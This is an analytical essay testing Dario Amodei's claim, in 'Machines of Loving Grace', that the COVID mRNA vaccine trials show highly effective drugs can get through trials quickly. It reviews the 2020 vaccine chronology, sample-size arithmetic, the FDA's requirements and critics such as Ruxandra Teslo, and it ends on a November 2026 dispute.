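# The COVID vaccine trials as evidence in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

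## What Amodei claimed and how the vaccine trials ran

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former researcher in biology and neuroscience, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The essay describes what advanced AI could do for the world if its development goes well. Amodei predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress within 5 to 10 years. New treatments must be tested on people in clinical trials, which usually take years. He addressed this obstacle in two paragraphs, and the only fast trials he cited were those of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

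Amodei discussed the vaccines in three sentences. He wrote that they "were approved in 9 months", much faster than usual, but suggested that approval should arguably have taken about two. He then argued more generally that delays of this kind, "~1 year end-to-end for a drug", are compatible with radical change in 5 to 10 years, as long as researchers run many projects in parallel and each project needs only "a few tries".

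Amodei's reasoning is about effect size, meaning how much better treated people do than untreated people. He thinks a lot of the slowness of trials, "though by no means all", comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Researchers need very large studies to distinguish such a small benefit from chance, and regulators then have to make a hard decision about whether the benefit is worth the harm. A drug with a large effect should avoid much of this difficulty.

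### The place of the example in the forecast

The forecast begins when what Amodei calls powerful AI arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He expects such systems not only to analyse data but also to design and direct experiments as a senior scientist would. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

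Amodei bases the figure of 50 to 100 years on a guess about the rate of discoveries. He argues that a few tools and techniques, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He thinks far more scientific talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. He does not go as far as a hundredfold, and he is "very skeptical" of getting a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and many have to follow one another.

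He lists other limits too. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments on people can take years, or decades when they measure long-term outcomes. Clean data are scarce, and living systems are too complicated to predict. Laws and institutions, including the legal requirements on clinical trials, add further delay. He concedes in a footnote that even if AI-driven science doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it by then. He therefore already accepts that trials are slow, and uses the vaccine passage to make the narrower argument that much better drugs would avoid a good part of the delay.

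Trial length matters to Amodei because it limits how many successive attempts fit in the window. If a treatment takes three attempts, each building on the last, researchers who need a year per attempt finish in three years, well inside the window. At ten years per attempt, the window closes about when the first attempt ends, however many other projects run alongside it. Amodei also hopes that better animal models or simulations will reduce the number of attempts in humans, but he presents that as a bonus on top of the one-year figure.

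### How long trials usually take

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the usual sequence of vaccine development in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, by Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), gives the average length of each stage. They compiled a dataset of 605 vaccine candidates in development between 1998 and 2009 and excluded abandoned projects from the averages.

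| Stage | Purpose | Usual number of volunteers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Safety and signs of protection in cells and animals | None | 1.5 years |
| Phase 1 | First safety check; side effects as the dose rises | Fewer than 100 | 2.5 years |
| Phase 2 | First evidence of effectiveness; common short-term side effects | A few dozen to hundreds | 2.9 years |
| Phase 3 | Further evidence of effectiveness and safety | Several hundred to thousands | 2.6 years |
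| Regulatory review | Decision on a licence | None | 1.2 years |

The total is 10.7 years. This is a rough average, because the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages and Pronker and colleagues assumed that stages never overlap. *Controlled Human Infections As a Tool to Reduce Uncertainty* gives a range of 8 to 18.5 years for vaccines. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from the summer of 2020, gives development times of 15 years for the human papillomavirus vaccine and 28 for the influenza vaccine, and calls the 12 to 18 months then under discussion for COVID-19 "highly optimistic". Pronker and colleagues also found that vaccines take significantly less time to develop than new chemical drugs, which are the subject of much of Amodei's forecast.

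### The chronology of 2020

Researchers in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus around 10 January 2020. Developers can start work on an mRNA vaccine with only the sequence. The vaccine carries genetic instructions for the "spike" protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The recipient's cells make the protein and the immune system learns to recognise it, so developers don't have to grow the virus.

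Two such vaccines matter here. The American company Moderna developed one with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pfizer and the German company BioNTech developed the other. Moderna's early dates come from a company statement that Pipeline Review carried in July 2020 under the title *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*. The company finished its first batch for human use on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February, 42 days after choosing the sequence, which puts the choice at 13 January. The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, 63 days after that choice, in a phase 1 trial that NIH said would enrol 45 healthy adults.

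Moderna's phase 3 trial began on 27 July, as NIH announced in *Phase 3 clinical trial of investigational vaccine for COVID-19 begins* (2020). Pfizer and BioNTech started recruiting for their own trial the same day. They had planned for 30,000 participants and later raised the number to 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. Moderna enrolled about 30,000. Both trials were far larger and faster than a typical phase 3 trial.

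In November Pfizer and BioNTech asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, for permission to distribute their vaccine. The agency's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, and the FDA gave permission the next day, three weeks after the request (Mezher, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*, 2020). It authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December (Healthcare Purchasing News, *FDA approves Moderna COVID-19 Spikevax vaccine*, 2022).

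In December 2020, the FDA authorised only emergency use. It gave full approval to Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 23 August 2021 and to Moderna's on 31 January 2022. The approval dates come from the agency's releases, which the city government of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reposted as *FDA Approves First COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) and *FDA Takes Key Action by Approving Second COVID-19 Vaccine* (2022).

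### Authorisation and approval

An emergency use authorisation lets people use an unapproved product during a declared emergency when no adequate approved alternative is available. The legal test is that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. FDA officials stressed when they announced the first authorisation that it was not an approval.

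For COVID-19 vaccines, the agency set a higher bar than that wording suggests. According to GAO, it wanted phase 3 results showing safety and effectiveness in "a clear and compelling manner". Its main concession was on follow-up time. Half of the participants in the Pfizer-BioNTech safety data had been followed for two months or less after their second dose. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) later noted that no data beyond two months existed at the first authorisation.

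A licence application typically includes at least six months of safety data on everyone in the trial. By the time of full approval, about 12,000 recipients of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had reached six months. FDA staff had also inspected the factories and run their own analyses of the data. Measured effectiveness had fallen from 95% to 91%. Monitoring of the wider public had by then revealed a raised risk of myocarditis and pericarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle and of the sac around it). The risk was highest in males aged 12 to 17, and the approved label carried a warning about it. Moderna also submitted further data for its approval, and CIDRAP's *FDA fully approves Moderna COVID vaccine, Spikevax* reports 93% effectiveness in the updated analysis.

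### Which nine months?

Amodei does not say when his nine months begin. Moderna's dates allow several readings.

| Counting from | To emergency authorisation (18 December 2020) | To full approval (31 January 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the sequence (about 10 January 2020) | 11 months | Nearly 25 months |
| First volunteer injected (16 March 2020) | 9 months | 22½ months |
| Start of phase 3 (27 July 2020) | Under 5 months | 18 months |

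Amodei's nine-month figure matches one entry in the table almost to the day, the nine months and two days between Moderna's first injection and its emergency authorisation. That interval suits a paragraph about clinical trials because it covers the whole period from the first test in people until the public could have the vaccine, though not the earlier design and manufacture. Alex Azar, then the US health secretary, counted "just over 11 months" from the start of the outbreak, in a statement that WNYC quoted in *FDA Authorizes COVID-19 Vaccine For Emergency Use In U.S*. That is close to Amodei's other figure of a year from end to end.

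"Approved" is not strictly accurate. Moderna's vaccine took 22½ months from the first volunteer to approval, and even the quicker Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took 19 months from the publication of the sequence. In everyday terms the error is small, because millions of people were vaccinated long before either approval. It matters more for the forecast, because emergency authorisation depends on a declared emergency, and a new drug for Alzheimer's disease or heart failure would ordinarily need standard or accelerated approval. The 10.7-year average also measures time to licensing, so the comparable figure for COVID-19 is roughly one and a half to two years, which is still extraordinarily fast.

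### What companies and governments did differently

GAO sent questionnaires to the six companies backed by the US government and interviewed their staff. It concluded that development "generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations". Every company still collected safety and immune-response data from a small group before moving to a large trial, but the companies could skip more work than usual or do more of it in parallel.

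Some of the work was done before the pandemic. Researchers studying the coronavirus that causes MERS had found how to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, and both mRNA vaccines used that design. No regulator had yet licensed an mRNA vaccine, but their developers had tested the technology against other diseases. All six companies told GAO that they used experience with their type of vaccine to support steps they would normally repeat for each product. One had more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies and saw no need for a separate one for COVID-19. At least half began testing in people before finishing certain animal studies, which they ran at the same time or replaced with data from related vaccines. One company also skipped the search for the lowest effective dose, accepting that it might give people more than they needed.

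The phases also overlapped. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. Moderna went from its first volunteer to phase 3 in 19 weeks, while the average project in Pronker and colleagues' data spent more than five years in phases 1 and 2. Part of the time saved came from shorter gaps between trials. Staff at one company told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks.

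Companies usually avoid such overlaps because each phase costs more than the last, and waiting for results protects them from paying for a large trial or a production line for a vaccine that fails. In 2020 governments and charities took on much of that risk. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, paid for Moderna's first clinical batch. In May the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. By the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. With that backing, firms could manufacture at scale while their trials were still running. Early manufacturing did not shorten the trials, but it nearly eliminated the wait afterwards. The first Americans outside a trial received the vaccine on 14 December, three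 days after the authorisation.

The trials also used sites, staff and procedures that were in place before there was a vaccine to test. Moderna's phase 1 trial ran at a research institute in Seattle that already belonged to NIAID's Infectious Diseases Clinical Research Consortium. For phase 3, NIH directed volunteers to the COVID-19 Prevention Network, which it had formed from existing trial networks, several of them built for HIV research.

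Regulators looked at data as it came in. In May the FDA gave Moderna's vaccine Fast Track status, which lets a company submit finished parts of an application for review before the whole is ready. In June the agency published guidance on which shortcuts it would accept, including reliance on data from similar products. Pfizer and BioNTech's later application for full approval built on the trial and manufacturing data they had already submitted for the authorisation.

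## The case that drugs which work well get fast trials

Ordinary statistics support Amodei's argument about effect size. He gives no figures for how much smaller a trial of a better drug could be, but they are easy to calculate with the standard sample-size formulas.

### How a larger effect shrinks a trial

Some trials measure an outcome on a scale, such as blood pressure or a memory score. Statisticians then describe the drug's effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how much individuals vary). Suppose the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Each group then needs about this many people:

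n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² ≈ 21 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 1.28 from the 90% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, a drug with half the effect needs a trial with four times as many people. A trial needs about 525 people per group to detect a *d* of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect, but only 33 to detect a *d* of 0.8, which they call large.

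Amodei's example was cancer drugs that add a few months of life. A survival trial's ability to detect a benefit depends more on the number of deaths than on the number of patients. Suppose half of untreated patients die within 12 months. If a drug extends that time to 15 months, researchers need to observe about 840 deaths to be confident that it works. If the drug extends it to 48 months, they need about 22, although they will wait longer for each death because the drug is keeping people alive.

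The COVID-19 vaccine trials also depended on counting events. In these event-driven trials, the companies analysed the data once a set number of volunteers had fallen ill. They then estimated the vaccine's efficacy, the percentage by which it cut the rate of disease. According to *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, by the FDA official Doran Fink (2020), the agency required an estimated efficacy of at least 50% and a trial that statistically ruled out a true efficacy of 30% or less.

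If the vaccine and control groups are the same size, a vaccine with no effect would leave half the cases among vaccinated people. At 30% efficacy, their share would be 41%. The trial has to show that the real share is below 41%, which takes many cases if it is 33% and very few if it is 5%. The table gives the number of cases needed for 90% power.

| True efficacy | Expected share of cases among vaccinated people | Cases needed to rule out 30% efficacy |
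|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | About 400 |
| 60% | 29% | About 150 |
| 80% | 17% | About 35 |
| 95% | 5% | About 12 |

The table leaves out the FDA's other requirement, that a vaccine's estimated efficacy be at least 50%. A vaccine with a true efficacy of exactly 50% would get a lower estimate about half the time, however large the trial.

### What the two trials found

Pfizer and BioNTech counted 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 95% according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. For Moderna's vaccine, Baden, El Sahly and Essink (2021) reported in *Efficacy and safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* that 30,420 volunteers had 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 94.1%. Both trials reached a decisive answer with fewer than half the cases that a vaccine with 50% efficacy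 would have needed.

The vaccine trials could have reached a conclusion with fewer cases than planned. Moderna's first interim analysis covered 95 cases, 5 of them in the vaccine group, as Clinical Trials Arena reported. By a rough calculation, that was enough to rule out an efficacy below about 86%. The company had planned its final analysis for 151 cases, according to Fierce Biotech, about the number needed to test a vaccine with 60% efficacy. Companies don't know in advance how well a product works, so they plan for a modest effect. A large effect saves time only if they have also planned to analyze the data early.

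Extra cases are still useful for measuring how protection varies with age. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of the pandemic and its vaccines, gives Moderna's efficacy as 95.6% in adults under 65 and 86.4% in older people. A trial that stopped at a dozen cases would have provided almost no information about this.

Effect size determines how many cases a trial needs, but how long those cases take to appear depends on how common the disease is and how many people have enrolled. In Moderna's placebo group, Baden and colleagues recorded 56.5 cases per 1,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year). The next table shows how long the cases would take to appear at that rate and at lower ones in a trial with 15,000 fully vaccinated people and 15,000 on placebo.

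| Yearly cases per 1,000 unvaccinated people | Wait for 12 cases, 95% efficacy | Wait for 400 cases, 50% efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 56.5 (Moderna's trial) | 5 days | 16 weeks |
| 5.65 | 7 weeks | 3 years |
| 0.565 | 16 months | 31 years |

In every row, the trial of the better vaccine reaches a result about 23 times sooner, which is a strong point in Amodei's favour. But if the disease is a hundred times rarer, even an excellent vaccine's trial takes more than a year. Similarly, a trial with 3,000 volunteers would take ten times as long as one with 30,000. The COVID-19 trials combined a very effective product, a common disease and huge enrolment, but Amodei mentions only the effectiveness in his explanation.

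### Why a large effect makes approval easier

Amodei also says that regulators find it easier to approve drugs with large effects. The FDA's reasoning in 2020 supports this. Fink warned that a weakly effective vaccine could do more harm than good, because people who felt protected might take fewer precautions. It could also make better vaccines harder to test. And if later products only had to be about as good as the first, each could be a little worse than the last. These concerns mostly don't apply to a vaccine that prevents 95% of cases.

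Expected effectiveness also influenced how much safety data the FDA required. For emergency use, it asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose, instead of the six months it usually wants for a licence. Krause and Gruber, of the FDA's vaccine office, wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that one could argue for longer follow-up, since some of the vaccines used technologies not yet used in any licensed product. They defended two months by citing the high effectiveness the agency would demand, long experience with vaccine side effects, and the urgency of the pandemic. It is hard to say how much the FDA would have shortened follow-up for an equally good vaccine in an ordinary year.

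Amodei's mention of an "accelerated approval track" fits the example less well. Accelerated approval lets the FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict the benefit patients care about. In 2020 the agency did not accept antibody levels as a substitute for counting COVID-19 cases, because scientists knew too little about which immune responses protected people. It instead authorized the vaccines for emergency use, based on direct evidence that they prevented disease.

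### Could approval have taken two months?

Amodei's remark that the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months is much harder to defend than his general argument. He does not say when the two months would start or which steps he would drop. If he counts from Moderna's first injection, as his nine-month figure suggests, the two months would have ended in mid-May 2020.

Moderna was still choosing a dose at that point. Its phase 1 trial gave 45 adults two injections of 25, 100 or 250 micrograms, 28 days apart. *Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports antibody results from day 57, which the first volunteer did not reach until 11 May. Three volunteers on the highest dose had severe reactions. The middle dose, which Moderna took into phase 3 and the public later received, produced about two-thirds as much antibody as the highest.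 Pfizer and BioNTech compared two vaccine designs at several doses in 13 groups of volunteers, according to *COVID-19 vaccine development*. Both designs produced plenty of antibodies, and the companies chose the one with fewer side effects.

Releasing a vaccine based on its antibody results and counting cases afterwards would have been faster. People died while the trials ran, and both mRNA vaccines turned out to work, but the FDA would have had to decide before knowing that. It also feared that a vaccine could make the disease worse. In the 1960s an experimental vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common childhood infection, had done so in some of the children who received it, and some animal studies of earlier coronavirus vaccines had shown similar lung damage. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the agency therefore wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo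 group, so that it could check whether severe illness was more common among the vaccinated. Moderna's first interim analysis had 11 severe cases, all of them on placebo, which gave reassurance that antibody data alone could not have provided.

Another option was a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers fell ill, a trial of roughly 50 people would be enough to show that a 95% effective vaccine worked. On Pfizer and BioNTech's schedule, it would take six weeks, with three weeks between doses, one week for immunity to build and two weeks of observation.

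*Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (Mezher, 2020) reports that Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, discussed the agency's position on challenge trials in July 2020. But before they can test a vaccine this way, researchers have to make a pure, well-understood batch of the virus and find a dose that infects people reliably without making them dangerously ill. Researchers in Britain ran the first COVID-19 challenge study, and they did not infect a volunteer until March 2021, three months after the FDA had authorised both mRNA vaccines. An earlier start could have shortened that delay, but researchers would still have had to choose a vaccine dose first. Challenge trials also usually recruit healthy young adults, so they reveal little about protection in the elderly.

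A trial of fifty volunteers would also provide very little evidence about safety. The FDA normally expects safety data from at least 3,000 vaccinated people for a preventive vaccine, however effective it is. The two-month follow-up rule also limits how short a trial can be. With Moderna's doses 28 days apart, a trial would need about three months even if every volunteer received a first injection on the opening day. Krause and Gruber explained that harms plausibly linked to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, and that two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. They also wanted to see whether protection faded after the early antibody response peaked. In the short term, it largely held. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* reported that Moderna's efficacy was still 93.2% after a median of 5.3 months.

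Rare harms are different, because longer trials barely help detect them. If nobody in a group of *n* people suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*. Zero cases in 30,000 vaccinated people would therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 10,000. Moderna's trial had 30,000 participants, but only half received the vaccine at first, so zero cases among them would rule out only rates above about 1 in 5,000. The limit is weaker still for a harm that falls mainly on one group. If a trial vaccinates 1,000 young men and none develops myocarditis, the risk to young men could be as high as 1 in 330.

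This is why the raised risk of myocarditis was found by monitoring the wider public. Following the same volunteers for another four months would probably have missed it too. So myocarditis is a better argument for careful monitoring after release than for delaying release. FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023) accepts that trials may be too small to detect infrequent reactions, and recommends that companies consider follow-up studies of myocarditis in particular.

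Amodei's claim is easier to accept if the two months begin after researchers have settled the dose and vaccinated their volunteers. That is ample time to show that a vaccine this good prevents a disease this common. Finishing within two months of the first injection in humans would have required the FDA to give up most of its safety follow-up and probably its evidence on severe disease. Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on two-month trials, because it allows about a year per drug.

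### How many tries fit in the window

The one-year figure matters much more to the forecast because Amodei allows each treatment "a few tries". Three successive rounds of trials would take 3 years if each lasted one year, but 24 if each lasted eight. Eight years is a realistic comparison because vaccines in Pronker and colleagues' dataset spent that long, on average, in phases 1 to 3. For three rounds of equal length to fit into ten years, each can last at most three years and four months, or 20 months if they must fit into five.

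The 24-year total is somewhat pessimistic. Many drugs fail in phase 1 or 2, and researchers can begin a new version as soon as one does. Only a drug that fails at the end of phase 3 takes up the full eight years.

Running many projects at once helps when researchers can design each one without waiting for the others' results. Suppose each of three designs has an independent one-in-three chance of working. Testing them together gives a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, in the time of a single round. Pfizer and BioNTech did something similar when they compared designs and doses side by side. But if researchers can only think of the third design after seeing why the second failed, they have to run the trials in order. If a hundred teams ran eight-year trials at once, they would learn very little until year eight, when they would learn a great deal.

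### Amodei's remarks in February 2026

Amodei discussed COVID-19 vaccines again sixteen months after the essay, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying more computing power if it expected such capable AI so soon. Amodei replied that the technology might arrive quickly but take longer to produce income, and gave medicine as an example. Even after an AI invents a cure, someone has to manufacture it and take it through the regulatory process. "We got the vaccine out to everyone," he said, "but it took a year and a half." He added that the world is still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after getting a vaccine. He expected AI-developed cures to spread faster than anything before them, but within limits.

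The year and a half does not contradict the essay's nine months, because it measures the time until people received the vaccine, while the nine months ended when regulators allowed its use. But the example, which was used in 2024 to show how fast a good product can move, was used in 2026 to show why even a good product takes time.

Later in the interview, Amodei said he worried about drug approval because he expected AI to speed up drug discovery so much that "the pipeline will get jammed up". He wanted reform that took account of a coming wave of drugs whose safety and effectiveness would be "really crisp and clear", and suggested that they might not need all the procedures designed for "drugs that barely work". He had also argued from effect size in the essay, but there he said that very effective drugs already moved faster through the existing system, whereas in the interview he thought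 the system would have to change to keep up with them. He was not very pessimistic about this, at least for rich countries, where he thought regulators would struggle to hold back a product that was clearly the best available and worth a lot of money.

The effect-size argument doesn't address his worry about a jam. A large effect shortens each trial and makes each decision easier, but the FDA still has to review every application, and its staff can handle only so many at once. The agency faced this problem even with COVID-19 vaccines. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021) warned that the FDA might decline to review further requests from developers who had not been working with it throughout. If powerful AI produced hundreds of excellent drugs a year, each could have a short trial and then wait a long time for review.

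## The case that trials stay slow even for good drugs

Amodei expects better drugs to have shorter trials. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press, 2026), Ruxandra Teslo argues that AI alone won't bring this about. Teslo has a PhD in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project. She was responding to Amodei's interview with Patel and doesn't discuss the COVID vaccines, but she disputes the idea he used them to support, which is that a good drug could get through its trials in about a year.

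She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but in the published transcript it is Patel who supposes that trials will take a year. The error hardly weakens her argument, since Amodei's 2024 essay gives about the same figure.

### A drug's chances and a trial's speed

Teslo's main complaint is that people confuse a trial's chance of success with its length. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, and most AI projects in biology try to raise that share. But a trial's length depends largely on other things, which don't go faster when researchers are confident. Staff have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators whose requirements are often unclear, and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states. Patients' bodies need time to process the drug and develop any side effects.

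Teslo disagrees with the argument that trials would become a formality if AI designed drugs that almost always worked, because she thinks trials do two jobs. Large phase 3 trials mainly check that a drug works and is safe. Researchers use small early trials to learn how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Teslo thinks AI would need data from many more early trials before it could predict results with near-certainty. Even then, each drug would have to show a benefit in phase 3, and for many diseases the benefit takes years to appear.

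This doesn't fully answer Amodei's 2024 argument, which was about effect size. A drug can be almost certain to work and still work only slightly better than its rivals, in which case it needs a huge trial. Teslo discusses very effective drugs only in a footnote, where she accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when interim results are overwhelming and that the FDA has faster routes for such drugs. She does not think this solves the general problem.

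### Osteoporosis

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can cause similar bone loss in rats by removing their ovaries, and the rats' response to a drug is a good guide to how people will respond. In phase 3, 83.7% of osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. If a high chance of success made trials quick and cheap, osteoporosis should be an easy field to work in.

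Instead, its phase 3 trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Teslo reports that only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development even though many patients need better treatment, and she blames the cost of proving a benefit.

The trials are so large because they count broken bones, and few people have a fracture in any given year, even among those at high risk. Fractures depend on falls, age and other illnesses as well as bone strength. A new drug also has to do better than existing treatment, which already prevents some fractures.

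Suppose 1% of patients on the existing treatment have a fracture each year, and a trial gives 6,000 people that treatment and 6,000 the new drug. If the new drug prevents 30% of the remaining fractures, the trial will record about 100 fractures a year in total. It needs about 330, by the same formula as for cancer survival, so it will take a little over three years.

The same arithmetic also supports Amodei's argument. If the new drug prevented 70% of the remaining fractures, the trial would need only about 29 fractures, which would occur in less than five months. A real trial would take longer because drugs take time to strengthen bone. Still, the osteoporosis example shows that trials stay long when drugs are likely to work but improve only modestly on existing treatment, not that they would stay equally long for a drug with a dramatic effect.

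The rat model reduces the number of attempts, as Amodei hopes better laboratory models will. At a success rate of 83.7%, developers need an average of 1.2 phase 3 trials for each success, compared with 1.7 at the usual rate. If trials took four years each and ran one after another, the higher rate would save about two years per success, although each trial would still take four years.

### Ageing and investment

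Drugs for ageing are even harder to test, because researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to prove that a drug extends life or keeps people healthy for longer. Even animal studies have this problem. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told the AI publication Transformer that researchers have no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan.

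Long trials also influence which diseases companies study. A drug's patent keeps running during its trials, so a slow trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA had accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. Getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by an estimated 7% to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole gap in funding.

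This is a problem for Amodei's plan to run many projects in parallel, because someone has to pay for them all. Governments could take on the financial risk of trials for osteoporosis or ageing, as they did for the COVID vaccines, but funding dozens of billion-dollar trials at once would be a much larger commitment than anyone has made to those fields.

### Surrogate endpoints

Teslo and Amodei both want better surrogate endpoints. If regulators accepted a rise in bone density as evidence of benefit, for example, an osteoporosis trial would not have to wait for fractures. In his 2024 essay, Amodei guessed that the most important thing missing from ageing research might be a reliable biomarker, a measurable sign of how fast someone is ageing. With one, researchers could test many treatments in the time a single trial of lifespan would take.

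Teslo thinks AI could help to find such markers, analyse data from many trials and model how a marker relates to the disease. But she describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials in which, by her account, the main obstacles were outside the science. The data were scattered among the companies that had run the trials, no company had much reason to pay for a marker that all its competitors could use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. AI could speed up the analysis, but companies would still have to agree to share their data.

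Markers of ageing are also harder to check than bone density, which researchers could compare with fractures in trials that had already measured both. To check a marker of ageing in the same way, they would need people who had taken a treatment that slows ageing and then lived long enough to show the benefit. No trial has yet supplied such evidence. Even a marker that predicts lifespan in untreated people could mislead researchers about a drug, if the drug changed the marker without slowing ageing.

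### The need for human data

Teslo also argues that AI will need data from human trials before it can design such good drugs. Developers train most AI systems for drug discovery on data from animals and from cells in dishes, which only partly resemble human disease. To make much better predictions, she says, the systems need rich data from people, which researchers get by running trials. The pace of trials therefore limits how quickly the AI can improve.

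The same problem applies to surrogate endpoints. AI could help validate biomarkers that would make trials faster, but Transformer points out that the data needed to validate them would have to come from trials running at today's speed.

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, shows what AI can do when the data already exist. It learned from a large, standardised collection of protein structures that biologists had built over decades, and scientists already had ways to check its predictions. Transformer notes that no such collection exists for cancer, which covers more than 200 diseases. Laboratories hold plenty of old records, but researchers often failed to record important variables, and even a very intelligent AI cannot recover those missing measurements.

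The COVID vaccines had an unusual head start in this respect, because researchers had already learned much of what they needed from their work on MERS.

A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press objected that she had the wrong kind of AI in mind. The reader argued that powerful AI would by definition need no more data than human researchers do, and that it might invent faster ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs matched to individual patients. The objection is fair, but most of the drugs that human researchers take into trials fail, so a system that merely matched them would not make trials a formality. Researchers would also have to test whether results in a simulation or a lab-grown organ carry over to people. They trust the osteoporosis rat because its results have held up in human trials.

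Laboratory experiments are also slow. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's 2024 essay, focuses on cell research rather than clinical trials. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. The price of synthetic DNA fell 200-fold in 25 years but has not fallen since 2020.

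Robots won't easily remove these delays. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining a project. A robot would have needed to notice an unexpected oily film.

Amodei had already conceded that biology is slow in these ways, and McCarty mostly wants to fix the problem. He suggests, for example, replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with a species that divides in under ten. Most of the delays he describes last days or weeks, and many laboratories can work at once, so these delays are less of a problem for the forecast than a four-year trial is. But they still slow the collection of data that AI would need to understand cells.

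### Regulatory reform

Teslo thinks governments could make trials much faster. She wants the United States to adopt something like Australia's system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator. American researchers usually also have to submit an application to the FDA. People in the industry told her informally that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. Her proposal would speed up the early trials that supply human data, but it would not shorten the wait for fractures in phase 3.

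In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei also called for reform. He predicted "many instances of interventions that work really well out of the blue" and urged regulators not to treat them with "excessive skepticism". As Transformer describes the disagreement, Teslo wants more and faster early trials, while Amodei wants trials to demand less. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, gives a reason for caution about his approach. AI may help researchers choose doses and find biomarkers, but a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

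Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reports that in April the FDA announced two pilot trials of cancer drugs in which it would monitor the safety and effectiveness data as they came in. The agency hopes this will cut review times. It might also shorten the pauses between phases, as prompt reviews did in 2020, but patients would still take just as long to improve or get worse.

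### The dispute of November 2026

Amodei made a bolder claim on 10 November 2026, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*). In August he had tweeted that saying AI will cure cancer was "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive.

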